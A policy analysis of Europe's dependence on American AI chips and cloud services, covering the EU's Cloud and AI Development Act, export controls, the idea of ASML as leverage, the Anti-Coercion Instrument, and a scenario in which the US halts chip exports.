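According to its specifications, Jotunn8 has about 70% of the B200's peak speed and more memory. That is a good result for a company that raised $46 million in its 2025 funding round, given that Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025. But peak speed does not show how fast a chip runs a real model, and Nvidia's newer Rubin is more than twice as powerful as the B200 by EuroHPC JU's scores.

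For new AI chips, software is probably a greater obstacle than speed. Most AI developers use programs built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a new chip needs its own version of much of this code. Running a trained model requires less of this code than training a new one, which helps explain why chip start-ups often begin with chips for running models.

A French data centre that bought VSORA's Jotunn8 chip would get its updates from a French company, and Nvidia could not cut off its supply. But the chip would still come under the American foreign direct product rule, because TSMC makes it with American equipment and its performance, 25,600, is well above the American threshold of 4,800. VSORA currently needs no American licence to sell it in France, but would need one under the November 2026 rule to supply a data centre in Singapore or São Paulo. The same rule also limits renting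 computing power to Chinese companies, and that limit would apply at about 470 Jotunn8 chips (12 million ÷ 25,600).

VSORA also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Europe does not make, and probably American design software for its next chip. The US government can block such software, as it did in May 2025 when it stopped sales to China for about five weeks. Jotunn8 also exceeds the EU's own export-control threshold of 6,000, so VSORA needs a French licence to export it outside the EU.

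### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, the same day as the new Chips Act. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and meet its needs by 2035, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Every member state would have to designate at least one zone where data centres get permits within 12 months.

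More data centres do not necessarily mean more European control. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Commission figures cited in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. According to Open Future, data-centre owners often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with these companies bring a faster return. Faster permits could therefore help American cloud companies as much as European ones.

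The Commission wants to change this through public purchasing. Nearly all cloud companies serving public authorities would have to meet at least the lowest of four levels of assurance. Governments would assess the risks of more sensitive uses, in fields such as health care, energy and defence, and decide which level each one needs:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU |
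| 2 | Staff in the EU as well. Foreign-controlled companies must prevent foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | European ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries |
| 4 | European ownership and control without exceptions, and control over all software |

Hogan Lovells' *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) compares this to SecNumCloud, the French government's security standard for cloud services. The proposal closes some public contracts to American companies but does not ban them outright. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, governments could depart from the rules only in exceptional cases and for a limited time.

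It is less clear whether the strictest level would also exclude American chips. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this level covers about 1% of public procurement and would effectively require European-made hardware. Inside Global Tech mentions only control over software. The software-only reading seems more practical, since a rule against foreign hardware would leave defence ministries without competitive AI chips.

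When they buy cloud and AI services, public authorities would also have to consider "Union added value", which includes the use of hardware designed or made in the EU. This criterion would count for up to 15 of 120 points, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. An American bidder with no European content could still win if it led by more than 15 points on price and quality. The preference might decide a close contest between cloud companies, but it is too small to make a provider abandon Nvidia.

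### What each plan changes

| | Buying the chip | Supplies and updates | Foreign law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | Mostly American chips | European cloud and AI software within four years, but drivers from the chipmaker | European operators, but US rules still cover the chips |
| European AI chips | A European seller, but production in Asia | Updates from a European company | US rules still cover advanced chips |
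| Cloud and AI Development Act | A small preference for European hardware | Software checks at the stricter levels | Limits on foreign-controlled cloud companies |

The EU is making the most progress in reducing its exposure to foreign law, but mainly where that law applies through the cloud provider. An American provider must obey American court orders and sanctions wherever its servers are. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to American authorities. A month earlier, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off its services to the court.

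European ownership greatly reduces this risk, but a European-owned provider may still depend on American software updates. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, sells Google's cloud technology from French data centres and received the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. Google cannot simply switch off the service, but S3NS still relies on Google for new software. If an American order stopped those updates, S3NS could keep the existing version running for a while, but the security risks would grow.

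None of the plans removes American export controls from the chips themselves. According to Inside Global Tech, the condition on foreign trade controls applies to foreign-controlled providers. A French-owned company could therefore apparently qualify as sovereign even if BIS decided whether it could rent its Nvidia chips to certain customers. This hardly matters for a hospital in Lyon that does not rent computing capacity to Chinese customers, but BIS could change the rules to restrict other customers too.

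### The Franco-Dutch declaration and the objections

In September 2026, France and the Netherlands issued a joint declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, on closing Europe's technology gap. They support "targeted and proportionate European content criteria" in public purchasing and public aid for digital infrastructure. They also call for a cloud framework that protects sensitive data from foreign extraterritorial laws, and for more European work on frontier AI models.

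The Dutch position has changed markedly. When the EU began drafting a security certificate for cloud services, France wanted the certificate's highest level to require European ownership. In 2022 the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the governments that objected, fearing higher costs, less choice and trade disputes. The drafters had dropped the requirement by 2024, and the certificate is still unfinished. The Cloud and AI Development Act would restore much of the requirement through a separate law, and the Netherlands now supports the general approach.

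The dispute over ASML probably helped change Dutch minds, although the declaration does not mention it. The two governments still left open whether "proportionate" means the Commission's 15 points or a much stronger preference, and which assurance levels American companies should be able to reach.

The US government had already listed the ownership requirements in the draft cloud certificate as a trade barrier. In the 2025 trade deal, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the US government could argue that the new levels break that promise. The Commission can answer that governments everywhere restrict who may handle their most sensitive data. This argument is strong for defence but weaker for ordinary services in transport or water supply, which the stricter levels might also cover.

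Industry is divided. The European Data Centre Association, whose members would benefit from faster permits, welcomed the proposal (EUDCA (2026)). Inside Global Tech warns that authorities might put off moving to the cloud until governments have finished their risk assessments, and that member states could set different levels for the same activity. A provider might then qualify to serve hospitals in one country but not in another. American companies are also adapting. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, with its own European management. The service might meet level 2, but Amazon's ownership would rule out level 3 unless the Commission approved the United States.

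Much of the debate in the Council and Parliament is therefore likely to be about that exception. To qualify, a country must have data protection rules that the EU accepts as adequate, keep its market open to European cloud companies, and be unable to force providers to disrupt their services. The United States would struggle to meet the last condition because its sanctions can force providers to cut off services. Governments that give more weight to trade could try to soften this condition, which would keep more suppliers in the market but remove much of the protection that level 3 is meant to provide.

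## Using Europe's own position in the supply chain as leverage

The gigafactories will run mostly on American chips, and even a European factory for advanced chips would need American equipment. Supporters of a rival strategy, which they call strategic indispensability, accept this dependence and want to make it mutual. Europe would concentrate on supplying things that others cannot replace, so that any government that cut off its chips would risk losing those supplies in return.

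### The argument and its premises

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, makes the fullest case for using Europe's supply chain position as leverage in its *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act*. It argues that foreign governments now threaten Europe's chip supply more than accidents do, and that more factories would not stop them. It cites ASML estimates that a 20% share of world production would take more than €250 billion of investment and still leave Europe dependent on others for the remaining steps. A factory also protects only the supply of chips it can make, whereas leverage could protect access to every kind of advanced chip.

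The reasoning has four premises:

1. Europe controls steps that every maker of advanced chips needs.
2. Nobody else can take over these steps soon.
3. Europe could credibly refuse to supply them.
4. The prospect of a refusal would stop other governments from cutting Europe off.

Bruegel adds that Europe's position brings two benefits without any threat. Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep lithography machines out of China, which gives Europe some influence over the policy, and countries that rely on European inputs have a commercial interest in keeping Europe supplied. ECFR wants the EU to bargain openly, for example by using lithography exports to gain access to computing power. It also wants the EU to bargain with Europe's industrial data and factories, because the drugs and machines that AI helps design still have to be manufactured. Those give Europe less leverage than lithography,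 since an American drug company can manufacture in many other places.

### What Europe can withhold

The first premise holds for EUV machines, which only ASML makes. ASML relies on about 800 suppliers to build them, according to *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), a paper from the Italian foreign policy institute IAI. Zeiss and Trumpf are almost as hard to replace. Other items that the Centre for Future Generations mentions depend more on companies outside the EU. The leading maker of vacuum valves for chip equipment is Swiss, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings.

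The second premise probably holds for several years. China's prototype EUV machine had not produced working chips when Reuters reported on it, and American start-ups are at an early stage. But using this leverage would encourage others to look for substitutes. In an earlier paper, the Centre for European Reform judged that controls might slow China's drive to replace foreign chip technology but would hardly end it, because Beijing has already seen that it is vulnerable. A European threat would show Washington that it is vulnerable too, and the United States has more of the industry needed to develop substitutes than China does.

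The third premise is the weakest. An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Trumpf makes the laser in Germany, but ASML builds the light source in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. If the EU blocked exports of the machines to American factories, Washington could block exports of light sources to the Netherlands, and ASML could not finish an EUV machine for anyone. The San Diego plant also needs the German lasers, so Europe and the United States share control of the bottleneck.

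Most of the EUV machines that print AI chips are in Taiwan. If ASML stopped servicing them, TSMC would make fewer chips for Europe as well, and Taiwan would suffer for an American decision. A ban limited to Intel's and TSMC's plants in Arizona would put pressure on the United States more directly. Refusing to sell those plants new machines might take a year or more to reduce their output, while a halt to servicing would work faster.

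There is some evidence for the fourth premise. *Tech War 2.0*, by Joris Teer of the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign policy think tank, describes how China sharply cut its exports of critical minerals during 2025 and forced Washington to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable (Teer, 2025). The case shows that control of a bottleneck can make the United States negotiate, but Beijing had advantages that Brussels lacks. Factories run out of magnets within weeks of a cutoff, and a single government decides on the licences. Unlike most EU members, China also doesn't rely on American forces for its defence.

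### Who would decide

Because national governments license exports, the EU cannot simply order ASML, Zeiss or Trumpf to stop exporting. ECFR thinks the Netherlands might refuse to use lithography as leverage because of the cost to its economy.

The proposed remedies differ in how much power they take from national governments. The Centre for Future Generations would move decisions about Europe's most important chip technologies to EU level. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a permanent European Semiconductor Security Council with binding powers to coordinate export controls. Bruegel suggests copying the EU's system for screening foreign investment, in which governments keep the final decision but share information and receive the Commission's opinion. Governments are most likely to accept Bruegel's version, but Washington could still pressure them one at a time.

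Some companies would welcome centralisation. The Centre for Future Generations cites a workshop at which lawyers and managers from ten European chip companies and research organisations rated the present system 2.78 out of 10 and a unified EU regime 6.44. They expected a single regime to more than double Europe's negotiating leverage with the United States. The sample is small, but it includes the kind of company that would have to follow the new rules.

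### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU already has one law that could bypass national licensing. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state take, change or drop a decision. The procedure has five steps:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
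| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Find that it is coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 |
| Hold talks and assess whether to respond | Commission | Up to 6 months, or longer if justified |
| Vote on the response | Committee of member states | No fixed limit |
| Wait before applying it | Commission | Normally up to 3 months |

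A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, so no single country has a veto. The possible responses include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment and intellectual property rights. The EU may also restrict exports, "including, where appropriate, on goods subject to export control". In principle the Commission could therefore stop shipments of ASML machines even if the Dutch government objected. The Netherlands could challenge this in court, because the regulation leaves the division of powers between the EU and its members unchanged. Any response must be proportionate and not exceed the injury to the EU.

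The Centre for Future Generations considers the instrument too slow for a chip crisis, because the procedure can take nearly a year. The time limits in the table add up to more than 15 months. The Centre also doubts that the instrument would cover a halt to chip exports that Washington justified by national security, since the EU has to show that the halt is meant to influence EU decisions. Under the regulation, the EU must consider whether the other country has a "legitimate concern that is internationally recognised", such as peace and security. But this is only one of five factors, so a national security justification would not by itself rule out using the instrument.

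The law also covers threats, which weakens the objection about speed. The EU can examine a threat, agree on a response and let it take effect on the day the other country acts. In August 2025 Trump wrote that unless countries removed their digital taxes and rules, he would "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", according to The Star's *Trump vows export curbs, tariffs in digital tax reprisal* (2025). He named both the measure and the demand, as the definition requires, although the EU would also have had to find the threat credible. The EU did not start the procedure.

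The MATCH Act would be another candidate, since allies would have to adopt certain controls or face American ones. The United States would answer that it has a recognised security concern and that the bill begins with negotiations, both of which count in its favour under the regulation. Governments are waiting for now. French trade minister Nicolas Forissier said on 30 November that they were worried but would see what Congress decided, Xinhua reports.

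### The blocking statute and its limits

The EU's blocking statute, Regulation (EC) No 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws on its list. The EU adopted it in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Companies can sue to recover losses that the listed laws cause them, and they can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage them.

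To use the statute against the MATCH Act, the Commission would have to add the American rules to the list. ASML would then break EU law if it followed an American order to turn away a Chinese customer, and American law if it ignored the order. The American penalties are much heavier and include losing access to American parts. In 2018 the EU updated the statute to protect trade with Iran, but the French oil company Total still gave up a large Iranian gas project rather than risk American sanctions.

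The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without explaining why, although it may have to prove in court that it was not obeying a foreign law listed in the EU's blocking statute. The statute is no use against a halt in AI chip deliveries, because it cannot make Nvidia deliver.

### If Washington stopped the chips

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the United States requires a licence for every AI chip bound for the EU, grants none, and promises to allow exports again once the EU drops its digital rules. European data centres keep running on the chips they have. If Europe normally buys 200,000 AI chips a year, the upper estimate based on Nvidia's sales, it loses about 17,000 a month. Operators with new data centres to fill suffer first, including the winners of the gigafactory tender.

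The Commission opens an examination under the Anti-Coercion Instrument. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the examination finishes on 1 July 2027 and the Council finds coercion on 9 September. The Commission decides on a response by 9 March 2028, and the measures apply from 9 June 2028. By then Europe has missed about 255,000 chips. A determined EU could act much faster, because Washington has stated its demand openly. With one month for the examination, eight weeks for the Council, one month to choose a response and no waiting period, the measures would apply in late June 2027, after Europe had missed some 65,000 chips.

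The EU would then have to choose what to do. The Centre for Future Generations wants a prepared menu of responses between doing nothing and banning ASML's exports. Its examples run from mild to severe, with different likely effects:

| Response | Likely effect on the United States | Main cost to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to research programmes, such as those at imec | Small at first, larger after years | Research partners and income |
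| Restrict licences for European technology | Moderate, but hard to enforce quickly | Lost fees |
| Control exports of gases, optics and other parts | Shortages once stocks run out | Lost sales, possibly for good |
| Suspend maintenance of ASML machines | Falling output at chip factories | American retaliation against ASML |

None of these measures is a good first move. The mild ones are too slow for a dispute that deprives Europe of 17,000 chips a month, and the severe ones could provoke Washington into cutting off the supply of light sources. The EU has a better first option outside the chip industry, where American cloud companies earn large sums from European customers. The Commission could lower the scores of American bids for public contracts, or exclude them. Public authorities could postpone new contracts more easily than replace existing services, and the companies affected have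 influence in Washington. Meanwhile, the EU could coordinate with other countries that face similar demands, as the regulation encourages.

If the EU restricted exports, a few companies would bear most of the cost. The Centre for Future Generations therefore proposes a compensation fund that the EU would fill in advance. If American customers accounted for 15% of ASML's €32.7 billion in annual sales, halting all sales to them would cost the company about €410 million a month. A fund of €2.5 billion could cover six months of those losses. It would not last long if the United States banned the supply of light sources to ASML, because that could put at risk the company's worldwide sales of about €2.7 billion a month.

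The Centre for Future Generations also wants the Council to approve automatic responses in advance for extreme cases, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The Commission's proposal for a new Chips Act contains no such mechanism.

The scenario would be harder for Europe if Washington cited smuggling and made no demand. The Commission would have to prove a hidden purpose, and governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation would have a reason to vote against the finding. The EU would then have little choice but to negotiate. Euronews' *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (2025) reports that Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025 to placate Trump, which may have encouraged him to use such threats again.

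### How much Europeans worry about Washington

In July 2026, EUISS and the French think tank Institut Montaigne published *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey* (Teer, 2026), which Teer wrote with Pierre Sel. Of the 237 people invited, 55 replied in April and May, most of them from chip companies and research organisations. Each respondent scored 20 risks to Europe's chip industry from 0 to 10, once for the threat to chip supply and once for the threat to the industry's competitiveness.

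| Risk over the next five years | Supply | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the Taiwan Strait | 8.20 | 6.05 |
| Foreign export controls on materials | 7.96 | 7.02 |
| Foreign export controls on chip technology and equipment | 7.47 | 7.31 |
| Foreign export controls on older chips | 7.15 | 4.75 |
| Foreign rules that restrict the EU's own exports | 6.02 | 6.16 |

The risk to materials comes mainly from China. For chip technology, Europe depends heavily on the United States, and the questionnaire gave Trump's threat over Nvidia chips as an example. Policymakers who responded gave controls on materials 9.00 for supply and controls on technology 7.00, while industry respondents gave them 7.33 and 7.59. Companies thus seem to fear losing American technology at least as much as losing Chinese materials.

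The survey is the first of its kind and does not score the two governments separately, so it cannot show that concern about Washington has grown, although news reports presented it as evidence of this. The claim comes from Teer, who told Reuters that dependence on Washington "seems to have become of much greater concern" under Trump's second administration, according to The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe’s chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026). He is probably right, since respondents who were asked what the survey had left out named the unpredictability of the American government and Europe's reliance on American cloud and AI services.

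Leverage alone would not remove these fears. For *Autonomy or Indispensability?*, Teer, Bosticco and Calcara (2025) consulted 50 industry leaders, policymakers and think-tank experts on four scenarios for 2035. They concluded that full autonomy is unrealistic, but indispensability without any autonomy would leave Europe unprotected. They recommended building on European strengths within partnerships with trusted countries.

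### A bargain with Washington

Europe could also bargain by offering to cooperate on China instead of threatening to withhold its machines. In an analysis published on 9 December 2026, the Centre for European Reform advises European governments to reject the unilateral approach of the MATCH Act and seek a deal with Washington on China. It considers a deal more achievable than before because Europe has become more united and more hawkish towards Beijing. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, also thinks a deal is possible, provided that EU countries keep their promises to depend less on China. The Centre for Future Generations wants guarantees of supply whenever a European company gives up exports for Western security.

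A concrete bargain might have three parts. All 27 EU members would control exports of the older DUV immersion machines that only the Netherlands now has on its control list, and the Dutch government would license servicing at named advanced Chinese factories much more strictly. The United States would exempt all 27 from licence requirements for AI chips and give long notice before withdrawing the exemption. Both sides would agree on changes to their control lists before publishing them. BIS already grants this kind of exemption for chipmaking equipment, and the bargain would extend it to AI chips.

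It would be hard to make the American promise last. BIS can rewrite its rules within weeks, and Congress can override BIS. A statutory guarantee would be firmer, but it would need votes from the same Congress that is considering the MATCH Act. Washington might also trade away controls, as it did with the Affiliates Rule in 2025, so the agreement would need to release Europe from its obligations whenever the United States loosened its own controls.

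European governments have never adopted the American aim of slowing Chinese AI as a whole, and Reiners points out that Europe benefits when Chinese models compete with closed American ones. A deal limited to machines for making advanced chips would be easier for Europeans to accept than one aimed at Chinese AI in general, though it might disappoint hawks in Congress.

The Netherlands would bear most of the losses, while all member states would receive the chips. Reiners expects that Beijing would make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Global Times, quotes Emmanuel Macron as saying on 2 December that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure". He did not name Washington or mention money. A compensation fund would be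 easier to justify here than in a trade war, because the losses would be more predictable.

Other allies could give Europe more leverage. Before Trump's return to office, Tordoir proposed in *It's up to the EU to hold back the great tech decoupling* a club of countries that also control bottlenecks in the supply chain, and argued that Trump would find it hard to snub. South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chemicals would make such a club powerful. But both countries depend on American protection even more than Europe does, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration, which the EU declined to sign.

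Washington may also see no reason to make concessions in return for controls that it can impose by law. Bosticco (2026) argues in *Why the United States Needs Europe* that the United States must offer its allies a stake in new technology to outcompete China, because Europe helps produce American technology as well as buying it. Europe could still offer help that an American law cannot easily secure, such as Dutch customs checks and close supervision of spare parts. But Europe has the most leverage before the MATCH Act takes effect, because afterwards Washington would already have much of what Europe could offer. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has said he will discuss the bill with the American side at the G20 summit in Miami.
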